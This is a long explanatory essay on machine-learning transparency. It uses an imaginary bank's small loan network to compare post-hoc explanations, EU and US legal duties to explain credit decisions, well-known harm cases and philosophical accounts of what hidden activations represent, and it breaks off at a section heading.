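# Transparency in machine learning and the question of what a model has learned to represent

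## What a decision model learns and what an explanation of it could describe

Transparency in machine learning is the extent to which people can find out how a trained model arrives at its outputs. It matters most where a model helps decide whether to give a person a loan, a benefit or an interview. Some of these models are neural networks, programs that turn input numbers into an output through chains of multiplication and addition. Their developers set up a procedure that finds the numbers to multiply by, rather than writing the decision rule themselves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A refused applicant therefore cannot learn from the design documents why the model refused her. Somebody has to work that out from the trained model, and their explanation could describe more than one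 thing.

### One loan application

An imaginary bank uses a very small network that takes three numbers from the application form: monthly income and monthly debt repayments, both in thousands of euros, and years at the present address. One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, repays 1,000 and moved in two years ago, so her input is 3, 1, 2.

The network multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. It does this twice, with different weights, to produce two intermediate numbers, A and B, replacing any negative result with zero. A and B form the hidden layer, called hidden because they are neither input nor output. A last step combines them into a score, and the bank lends if the score is zero or more.

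- A = income − repayments = 3 − 1 = 2.0
- B = 5 − years at address + 0.5 × repayments = 5 − 2 + 0.5 = 3.5
- score = A − 0.8 × B + 0.5 = 2.0 − 2.8 + 0.5 = −0.3

The bank turns her down. Eleven weights and constants determine everything this network can do. ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million and needs some ten billion operations to classify a single picture, according to Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) in *Explaining Explanations*. Hardly anyone could use a list of every parameter and operation, although they point out that it would be a perfectly complete explanation.

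The weights come from training on past loans, for which the bank has recorded whether each customer repaid. Training starts with small random weights, runs the old applications through the network and measures how far the scores fall from the known outcomes. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the total error, shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats, often thousands of times. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the method that made this practical for networks with hidden layers. The programmer at the bank chose the three inputs, the number of hidden units, the past records and the measure of error, but B's tendency to rise with a recent move and with heavy repayments came from training.

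Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The network received a person and a relationship ("Colin", "has aunt") and had to produce the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as English or Italian, old or young. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, the network also got the remaining four right. The weights showed that one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another represented generation, and a third represented the branch of the family. The task had not specified any of these distinctions. Later and larger networks have proved harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues report, a single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader.

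### What the hidden numbers might stand for

A hidden activation is the list of numbers that an inner layer produces for one input. For the refused applicant, it is (2.0, 3.5). A learned representation is a pattern of hidden activations, shaped by training, that stands for some property. Philosophers and engineers dispute which further conditions a pattern must meet to count as standing for something.

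A is easy to name because it is the money left over after repayments, but B is harder. A loan officer might call it instability. If the bank's younger customers have mostly moved more recently, B also correlates with age, although the form has no box for age. Or B may have no ordinary name. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may contain reusable units of information that people have no words for.

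On the figures above, the applicant's score depends on the date of her move and would be the same if she were sixty. An explanation that gave her youth as the reason for the refusal would be citing a surface correlate, a feature that is correlated with the model's output but that the model doesn't use to compute it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Suppose one careless branch of the bank, next to a new housing estate, made most of the bad loans in the records. Recent movers would then default more often in the training data, so the network would learn to rely on years at the address, and this rule would fail in a city where reliable people move for work. An explanation that names this feature would be correct because the network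 does use it, and useful because the rule is bad. Good test results do not rule out a shortcut. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that even a network that gets every item in a dataset right may have learned something other than the rule that generated the answers.

### Explanations produced afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual approach, in which developers build whichever model performs best and then analyse it in a second step. In one example, a two-layer network predicts the strength of concrete. For one sample, the explanation attributes the low predicted strength to little cement and a short curing age, partly offset by a large amount of blast furnace slag.

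Five families of methods recur in the literature.

- Input attribution gives each input feature a score for its share in the output, which for images makes a map over the picture.
- A counterfactual explanation states a change in the input that would have changed the decision.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the applicant's age group, from hidden activations.
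- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites hidden activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list.
- Language models can also state their own reasons in words, when a user asks for them or as part of an answer.

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model produced its output. A plausible explanation can convince the applicant and the bank's lawyers without being faithful.

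### Three things to describe

Gilpin and colleagues divided explanations of deep networks into those of processing (why does this input lead to that output?) and those of representation (what information does the network contain?). A slightly different division is more useful for decisions about people, because one can study processing from the outside or the inside, and because much of what is offered as explanation is not about the model. An explanation may describe the model's input–output behaviour, its internal computation, or facts about the applicant and people like her.

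Input–output behaviour is the easiest to examine, since anyone who can run the model can change an input and watch the score. With two and a half years at her address, the applicant would have scored 0.1 and received the loan. An income of 3,400 would have had the same effect. Both counterfactual explanations are true. An attribution could instead compare her with an average customer, who earns 4,000, repays 1,000, has three years at the address and scores 1.5. Her score is 1.8 points lower, of which income accounts for 1.0 and years at the address for 0.8. Repayments receive an attribution of zero because hers are average. Yet if she cut them from 1,000 to 700, she would score 0.12 and get the loan. This illustrates the general warning in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the output.

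The same technique works on models that nobody could follow by hand. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) gave five openly available language models from 2024 the role of loan officer and described applicants identically except for the word stating their race. They switched off random variation, so they could attribute any difference in the answers to that word. One model, a version of Mistral, generally proposed higher interest rates for the Black applicant when credit scores were low, and the gap narrowed as scores rose. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders do not normally hand decisions to a language model in this bare form, but the experiment is very direct evidence of how these models respond to the word.

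None of this settles the internal computation. Suppose a rival bank has trained a network with different hidden units:

- C = income + 0.8 × years at address = 3 + 1.6 = 4.6
- D = 1.4 × repayments = 1.4
- score = C − D − 3.5 = −0.3

The score is the same because the two networks agree exactly for every applicant whose income covers the repayments and who has spent five years or less at the address. Within that range, every attribution and counterfactual based only on inputs and scores is also identical for both. A second applicant earns 2,200, repays 1,000 and has lived in her flat for three years. Both networks give her −0.3 as well. The original bank's hidden layer has different values for the two women, (2.0, 3.5) and (1.2, 2.5), while the rival's has (4.6, 1.4) for both because C has already merged income with length of residence. The original bank's model therefore keeps a separate record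 of how settled a person is and the rival's does not, but the scores do not reveal this difference.

An auditor could tell these two networks apart by testing them on applicants with ten years at the address. Such tests can't always distinguish models, however. Barez and colleagues stress that models with identical input–output behaviour may work quite differently inside, with one relying on features that hold up in new conditions and another on brittle shortcuts.

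The pair also shows that an explanation can be faithful in one sense and not in another. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's internal steps. The rival's formula, offered as an explanation of the original network, would match its outputs for nearly all recent movers but not its internal steps.

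A hidden layer can encode information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the form also asks for the number of children, and a third hidden unit copies that number but has zero weight in the final score. A probe could read the number perfectly from the hidden layer, but no decision would depend on it. To find out whether the model uses what it encodes, researchers have to intervene by deliberately changing hidden activations and observing the output. Cook and Kazinnik traced the racial cue through the layers of their models, then altered the hidden activations to counteract it. The average gap in loan terms between white and Black applicants shrank by a third, and by up to 70% in the worst cases. So what they altered did affect the outcome, but it probably didn't carry the cue's whole effect, since two thirds of the average gap remained.

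The network lowers the score of people who have just moved, but this doesn't show that moving makes applicants less likely to repay. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows how easily an attribution can end up describing the world instead of the model. The team trained a simple linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out body mass index. One standard attribution method, which ignores correlations between features, gave body mass index no credit. Another, which takes them into account, gave it some credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. For a refused borrower, Chen and colleagues recommend the first method, and they tested this advice on records from the lending site LendingClub. When they set each applicant's features to the average one by one,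 in the order the attribution ranked them, the predicted risk of default fell far faster with the first method's rankings. Biologists looking for the genes behind a drug response may reasonably prefer the second method, since they care about the disease and not about one particular model. Even an attribution that is "true to the model" is true only to the function from inputs to score, which our two banks share for most recent movers.

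Confusion between the model and the applicants is common in work on discrimination. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, used 30,000 credit records from Taiwan and trained separate models to guess a customer's gender from the other entries. The best reached 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They conclude that credit models discriminate through stand-ins such as age, marital status and credit limit. What the guessing test establishes is that the records carry some information about gender, and not very much. Whether a given credit model exploits it is a separate question, and one that has to be put to the model. (Theirs were a logistic regression and a set of decision trees, so there was no hidden layer to examine.)

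### What people ask, and what the methods measure

When the refused applicant asks for the bank's reasons, she seems to be asking about the internal computation, that is, how the model represented her and how that led to the refusal. She may also want to know what to change before she applies again, and the model's input–output behaviour is enough to answer that. Input attribution and counterfactual explanations, the methods she is most likely to meet, measure this behaviour. The central question is whether they also recover what the network has learned to represent, or only features that correlate with its decisions.

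Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this question. Reports of harm show what people have lost, and legal texts show what institutions owe them; together these determine how much an outside description is worth. Conceptual arguments set the conditions under which B would count as representing instability, age, or anything else. Mathematical results can show that no method of a given type could distinguish our two banks, however well designed. Audits of working models find real shortcuts, but usually without a known right answer to check against. In controlled tests, researchers create a known answer by planting a rule in a model. They then check whether the explanation includes that rule and whether people who read the explanation understand the model better.

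The remaining kinds of evidence come from inside the model. Decoding studies use probes and sparse autoencoders to establish what information a hidden layer contains, but the model may not use that information, as with the number of children. Intervention studies test whether the model uses it, but they may push the network into states that no real application would produce. For language models, researchers can also compare the reasons a model writes down with what its hidden layers were doing when it produced the answer.

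## Reported harms and what the law requires to be explained

Some people harmed by automated scores went to court or gave evidence to an official inquiry, so there are records of what they asked and how they were answered. Three of these cases are often cited in writing on transparency, but they are weaker evidence about neural networks than that writing tends to suggest.

### Teachers, parents and a phone customer

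The school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers with a statistical system called EVAAS, owned by the software company SAS. The system estimated how far a teacher's pupils had progressed on standardised tests compared with the state average, and the district used the result when deciding whose contracts to end. A group of teachers and their union sued. In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their own scores. SAS kept the program secret even from the district, which had never audited it. During the lawsuit the company gave limited access to the teachers' expert, who still could not reproduce the scores.

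Mistakes were also hard to fix. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score. The judge let the teachers proceed with their claim that the district had denied them due process, meaning a fair chance to contest the loss of a job, but dismissed their other constitutional claims. The two sides settled that autumn, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not check.

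In the Netherlands the damage was far greater. For years the tax authority accused parents of defrauding the childcare benefit scheme and demanded back a whole year's payments over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Parents who asked what they had done wrong got no proper answer, and some received case files with many pages blacked out. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all failed these families. The government resigned a month later.

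From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model in choosing whom to investigate. The model scored applications, and staff examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that for part of this period one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that the official who opened a flagged file saw the score but no reason for it. However, the model did not set the repayment rule or black out the files. In the cases that first exposed the scandal, investigators had pursued the customers of a single childminding agency as a group.

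The Austrian case began with a much smaller loss, when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost her ten euros a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which EU data protection law entitles her to. The Vienna city authorities were responsible for enforcing that ruling but declined to do so. CK went back to court, and the judge asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what exactly the company had to explain to her.

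### Why nobody could explain the score

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. The first is that companies and governments keep systems secret. The second is that most people lack the training to read code or statistics. The third is that a machine-learning model can be opaque even to an expert with full access, because training produced its workings and they need not resemble how a person would do the task. Her examples include a neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network's hidden units do not divide up the task this way.

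Only the opacity of the learned model itself raises the question of what the model represents. The imaginary bank in the previous section could end the secrecy by publishing its eleven weights and constants, and it could pay a statistician to explain the calculation to the refused applicant. The applicant would still not know whether B stood for instability, age or something that has no name.

Secrecy caused most of what went wrong in Houston. EVAAS is a linear statistical model, not a neural network, and a statistician with the code and data could have recomputed the scores. Few teachers could have done this themselves, so lack of expertise also mattered. The Dutch parents faced secrecy and official indifference. The risk model had learned from earlier applications and may also have been hard to interpret, but neither official inquiry described a neural network. Dun & Bradstreet kept its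 method secret, and the dispute in Luxembourg was about what the company had to disclose, regardless of the kind of model it used.

The three cases show how people are harmed when an institution cannot or will not account for a decision, but none documents a harm caused by an unreadable hidden layer. The data protection rules that CK relied on apply equally to a simple points table and a neural network.

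### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. There are exceptions, for example where a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then usually demand human intervention, present their case and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) adds the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. For years lawyers disputed whether this gave people a right to an explanation of their own case or only to a general description of the system.

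In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender draws strongly on that score. It rejected the argument that the agency only supplies a number and the bank decides. The case concerned SCHUFA, a large German agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and the outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. In its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court wrote that scoring is "permitted only under certain conditions".

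In CK's case, the Court then decided what a company in this position must tell people. Its judgment of 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her own data, which datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes from paragraph 66. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and according to the Court's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it must enable her to challenge the decision.

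Dun & Bradstreet could not meet this duty by handing over the algorithm. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible to the person concerned. A printout of the imaginary bank's eleven numbers would fail for the same reason, even though it would be complete and true. The Court suggested instead telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. It offered this as information that the Austrian judge could find sufficient, not as a requirement, though some commentators present it as one. The bank would probably meet the duty by writing to tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with six more months at her address, or 400 euros more a month.

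A company cannot refuse simply by invoking a trade secret, either. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, treats this balancing as a central part of the ruling. The process resembles the Houston expert's limited access to the SAS code, except that in Europe the applicant does not have to sue to start it.

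From 20 November 2026, member states must apply the new Consumer Credit Directive, which gives loan applicants a more specific right to an explanation. Under Article 18(8), when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation, express her point of view and ask for a review. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision (Górski 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*). The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but the directive applies whenever automated processing plays a part, so a bank cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign the refusal.

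Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers more than credit decisions. It lets a person require an organisation that uses a high-risk system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and the evaluation of workers, so the list covers uses like those in Houston, the Netherlands and Austria.

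Górski argues that Article 86 nevertheless does not apply to credit scoring. Its third paragraph limits the right to an explanation to cases where no other EU law provides it, and the Consumer Credit Directive does. But this exclusion applies only "to the extent" that another law grants the same right. If the directive gives an applicant less than Article 86 does, she could still try to rely on the AI Act for the rest.

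### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as scheduled. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force six days earlier and postponed the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027, but the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the law amends no article between Article 77 and Article 95.

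For now, the right applies to very little, because it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its makers and users only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this exempts every current credit-scoring system until December 2027, and a bank that doesn't significantly change its model's design after that could stay exempt. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

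A court might read the exemption more narrowly. Recital 39, which gives the European Union's reasons for it, mainly concerns manufacturers, who may keep selling an unchanged product without new certification. A duty to answer a refused applicant's letter is not a design requirement, and a bank could meet it without changing the model.

### Refused credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal ones. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and advises that giving more than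 four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short.

The commentary also allows more than one way of picking the principal reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Compared with the average customer, the imaginary bank's applicant loses 1.0 point on income and 0.8 on years at her address, so the bank's letter would list income first. Suppose the people who only just pass earn 3,000 euros, repay 1,000 and have two and a half years at their address. Compared with them, she loses 0.4 points on years at her address and nothing on income, so the letter would leave income out, even though the network and the applicant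 are the same.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In May 2022 it told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons, so a lender that cannot identify the reasons may not use the model. According to a footnote, post-hoc explanation methods only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. In September 2023 the Bureau added that lenders may not simply tick the nearest item on its sample form. If the algorithm marked an applicant down for her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

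Neither circular created a new duty. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies even if the circulars are withdrawn. An agency can easily withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. A lender or applicant should check that either circular is still in effect before citing it.

### How far into the model these duties reach

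The two imaginary banks, whose networks give the applicant the same score from different hidden layers, are a test of whether any of these laws requires banks to explain the learned representation. In America, both banks could list income and length of residence as their reasons. In Europe, both could tell her that six more months at her address would have been enough. In each case the two banks' letters would be identical and, judging by the current legal texts, lawful.

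The Court's phrase about the procedure and principles "actually applied" comes closest to covering what happens inside the model. It rules out an invented rationale, and a lawyer could argue that a network's procedure includes the intermediate quantities it computes, such as B. The rest of the judgment makes that argument difficult, because the Court wanted CK to understand which of her data the company had used and how, it declined to accept a description of every step, and its example concerns only the result. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An organisation could meet both requirements by saying that an employee followed the score, and that income and length of residence had lowered it.

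Authorities may see more than applicants do. Once the postponed rules apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation on design, logic, parameters and performance. But a developer can document all of this without knowing what the hidden units have learned to represent. The amending regulation also lets the European Commission's AI Office order companies to provide access to, and explanations of, certain systems built on general-purpose models. An inspector could use this power to have the hidden layers examined, but it does not require anyone to have interpreted them beforehand.

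The laws do require explanations to be accurate, but in practice this easily becomes accuracy about inputs and outputs. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) translates the Act's explanation duties, including Article 86, into properties that an explanation method should have, such as faithfulness to the model's true reasoning. It rates ten widely used methods from 1 to 5. The three researchers took initial estimates from ChatGPT and changed all of them after reviewing the literature. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, scored 5 both for naming only features that influence the output and for naming all of them. LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour around one case, scored 2 on both.

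All ten methods are model-agnostic, meaning they do not depend on what is inside the model, so they could not distinguish the two banks' networks for most recent movers. A top score can therefore show only behavioural faithfulness, which is a match with the model's outputs. Sovrano and colleagues warn that their scores are relative judgements and do not prove that a method complies with the law.

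### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Some legal and philosophical work from 2026 argues that even with an accurate technical explanation, a refused applicant would struggle to challenge the bank.

Górski argues that such an explanation doesn't address whether the decision was justified. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody came to a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the set of reasons that support it. An applicant might learn from an attribution that being 55 contributed 40% towards her rejection, which belongs to the context of discovery. She still wouldn't know whether the bank was entitled to count her age, or why it thinks the refusal was right. Górski therefore reads the right to explanation broadly, to include a legal justification as well as a technical account.

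However, a justification alone would be risky, because a bank could write a sound defence of a refusal that its model had reached on different grounds. The applicant could expose this only if she also had a faithful account of what the model did. Górski's broad reading includes both the justification and the account, which is a better position than the title of his paper suggests.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start from a loan applicant who wants to contest a bank's refusal because she believes she would have repaid. Most technical work on explanations for individuals has concentrated instead on recourse, which is for people who accept the refusal and want to know what to change.

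They then examine how much a counterfactual explanation proves. The bank's applicant learns that she would have received the loan if she had lived at her address for six more months. She may fairly object that two applicants so alike should get the same answer, but this shows at most that one of the answers is wrong, and the bank can reply that it should have refused the other applicant too. LIME might reveal that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. That points to a mistake in the model somewhere near her case, but doesn't establish that the bank decided her case wrongly.

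Freiesleben and colleagues identify other evidence that should persuade a bank, by its own standards, to reconsider. Its records may be wrong. If the applicant has in fact lived at her address for three years, her correct score is 0.5 and she should get the loan. The bank may also have overlooked something that outweighs the information on the form, such as a long record of punctual repayments elsewhere. Finally, equally well-supported models may give conflicting predictions about her, which they call predictive multiplicity.

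The two imaginary networks can disagree about, for example, a retired man living partly on savings who has an income of 1,000 euros, repays 2,000 and moved six years ago. The original network gives him 0.5 and he gets the loan, while the rival's gives him −0.5 and he does not. If the past records contain only people on whom the networks agree, they provide no reason to prefer either network, so the rival bank has no good grounds for treating its own answer as right. To argue this, the man would need to know that the other model exists. Evidence of these kinds can be provided without interpreting a hidden layer, and Freiesleben and colleagues maintain that existing EU law gives people some rights to it.

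Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more sympathetic to counterfactual explanations. A company can easily generate them for any model without examining its internals, which answers the complaint that a right to explanation demands too much of institutions. Readers also don't need statistics to understand them, since children learn to reason about what might have been somewhere between the ages of five and twelve. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who made the method popular in 2017, expected it to help people contest decisions as well as adapt to them, because it shows which facts the outcome depended on.

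Huang and Grote doubt that the explanations companies now provide can fulfill this second hope. An applicant who hears that she needed 400 euros more income learns nothing about a wrong date in the bank's records. The fault may also lie in what the developers trained the model to predict. An American health-care score, for example, used costs as a measure of medical need, and a counterfactual about one patient would not reveal that. Huang and Grote assign such questions, which concern the model as a whole, to experts and to the institutions that use the model. They do not expect an individual applicant to establish that a model is unreliable.

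They propose letting the applicant submit a limited number of altered versions of her own data and see the model's decision on each, instead of receiving one counterfactual that the bank has selected. Entering the true date of her move would show her whether the error was the reason she was denied the loan. Choosing her own tests would also protect her from a bank that prefers to mention income when the more embarrassing factor is where she lives or how long she has lived there.

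*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) bases a similar proposal on legal records. Stewart collected 168 cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025 and noted how much evidence about the system the claimants had obtained. Among finished cases, claimants succeeded in 1 of 11 without access to such evidence, 56 of 58 with partial access, and 45 of 51 with full access. The six failures with full access were all claims against online platforms, which have statutory immunity in the United States.

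The contrast is weak evidence that access helps claimants win, even though it looks overwhelming. Only eleven finished cases are in the group without access, and Stewart coded all of them alone. He acknowledges that selection very probably produced much of the difference. His coding rule also made claimants with a strong case more likely to end up in the group with access. In doubtful cases, he recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general.

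One of his examples is more persuasive than the totals. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software had rejected older applicants. According to the Commission's complaint, a woman the company had rejected reapplied with the same details but a later date of birth, and it offered her an interview. This was a counterfactual test, and it worked because the software contained an explicit age limit. It could not have worked on the imaginary bank, whose form has no box for age, so she would have had to find out whether B was a proxy for age.

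## Conceptual arguments about what counts as a representation

An applicant may suspect that B, a number inside the bank's network, is a proxy for age, and so that it represents age. Measurements can show how closely B follows age, but not whether that is enough for B to represent it. A crowded beach and a thermometer are both good evidence of warm weather, but only the thermometer represents the temperature. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of the difference, and the same hidden layer can count as a representation under one account but not another.

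### What makes an output mean "high risk"

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a mortgage applicant, Lucie. Her bank's neural network, SmartCredit, gives her a credit score of 550, which marks her as high risk, and the bank turns her down. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness rather than of something else. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, and lets her watch her data pass through it. She points to a unit in the middle whose first output is 13,483 and asks what it means. The bank answers that no single number in the network means anything, and that only the network as a whole assesses her.

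Cappelen and Dever think that Lucie and the bank are looking in the wrong place. A banknote's value depends on what people do with it, so nobody could discover why it is valuable by studying its threads under a microscope. They hold that meaning works similarly, and that what a word or thought stands for depends partly on things outside a person's head. This view is known as externalism, and they model it on Saul Kripke's theory of names. A person who knows only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist can still talk about him, because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name to the occasion when his parents chose it.

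SmartCredit has never named anything and does not intend to use words as others do. Cappelen and Dever therefore argue that its training takes the place of naming. Programmers labelled past cases "high risk" or "low risk", and the training procedure adjusted the network until its outputs matched the labels. On their account, the output means high risk because the programmers used that property to train the network.

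It is harder to say exactly what the output means. Suppose a programmer called Pat wrongly labels three reliable customers as high risk. The output might then mean "high risk", or it might mean "high risk or one of these three". If Pat also makes up some of the training cases, it might mean "someone Pat would consider high risk".

Even the measure of error used in training can affect what a network's output represents. Suppose SmartCredit gives a man a 0.01 probability of being high risk, and he is high risk. If it had given 0.001 instead, the penalty would have been less than 2% larger under the Brier score but 50% larger under log-loss. Log-loss therefore pushes a network harder to avoid confident mistakes. If SmartCredit's worst mistakes concern bitcoin speculators, its output could represent being high risk under one measure and being "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" under the other.

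Cappelen and Dever would choose the interpretation that gives the network's users the most knowledge. Which interpretation does so depends on how many speculators live nearby and what the bank does with the scores, so the same weights could mean different things in different towns. An externalist can accept this, but it will surprise anyone who expects a network's meaning to depend only on what is inside it.

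Cappelen and Dever's account applies to the network's output but hardly to its hidden layer. The two imaginary banks both trained their networks on whether customers repaid, so on this account the networks' scores mean the same thing even though their hidden layers differ. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that they have revealed nothing about SmartCredit's internal reasoning and that Lucie still has no justification for why she was refused.

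They still doubt that studying the network's computation would help her. They argue that people have explained their decisions for thousands of years without knowing how their brains work, so explanation cannot require knowledge of internal structure. But it doesn't follow that such explanations are accurate. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had affected their choice. A bank that explained its model in this way would give Lucie the kind of explanation people usually give one another, but it wouldn't tell her why she was refused.

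### The engineer who doesn't care

Cappelen and Dever debate throughout with an imaginary engineer called Alfred, who builds AI systems and thinks talk of meaning is a waste of time. If his pedestrian detector beeps and the driver swerves, he has succeeded, whatever the beep means and whatever mechanism produced it. In his view, SmartCredit is a tool like a hammer, and people who say it "tells" the bank something are speaking loosely.

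The philosopher in the dialogue asks Alfred about a program that examines photographs of moles for signs of cancer. A programmer changes its on-screen message from a probability of malignancy to "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". Alfred insists that it would still be a medical program, because its training made it one. That concession brings him close to Cappelen and Dever's own account, in which the training history, rather than the wording on the screen, determines what the output is about.

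At the end of the book, they consider a better answer Alfred could give. He could treat an output as evidence, as a doctor treats a rash, and claim only that it is reliable. They reply that he doesn't know what his detector reliably detects. A network trained to recognise stop signs responds to some property of the pixels shared by the signs in its training photographs, and nobody may be able to say which. A few pieces of coloured tape on a sign, which a human driver would ignore, can make the network fail.

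Alfred still has some grounds for trusting the detector, because he can test it on photographs he kept out of the training. Success there is good evidence about similar photographs. He can't rely on that evidence when conditions change, because the detector may have learned a shortcut that fails there. To predict where it will fail, he has to find out what it responds to. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a full theory of such reliability would turn into a theory of content, but they don't claim to have refuted Alfred.

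### A direction that follows the postcode

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. A paper map and the same map on a phone are different vehicles with the same content, the layout of the city. In a network, the vehicle is a pattern of hidden activations, and the content is whatever the pattern stands for. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that machine-learning researchers use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. So a report that a network "has a postcode feature" may mean that somebody has found a pattern, or that they know what the pattern stands for.

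Suppose the imaginary bank replaces its small network with one that has 200 hidden units. The new network receives a year of account transactions but not the postcode. A researcher finds a direction in the hidden layer, meaning a list of 200 weights, one for each hidden unit. She multiplies each unit's activation by its weight and adds the results to get a single reading. The reading is high for most applicants from Riverside, a poor district with its own postcode, and low for most others.

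The vehicle is easy to specify, since anyone with the 200 weights can calculate the reading. The content could be living in Riverside, paying a low rent, shopping at a certain supermarket, or having poor neighbours. Or the direction may have no content and merely correlate with the postcode, as the size of the crowd on the beach correlates with the temperature.

### Information, usability and use

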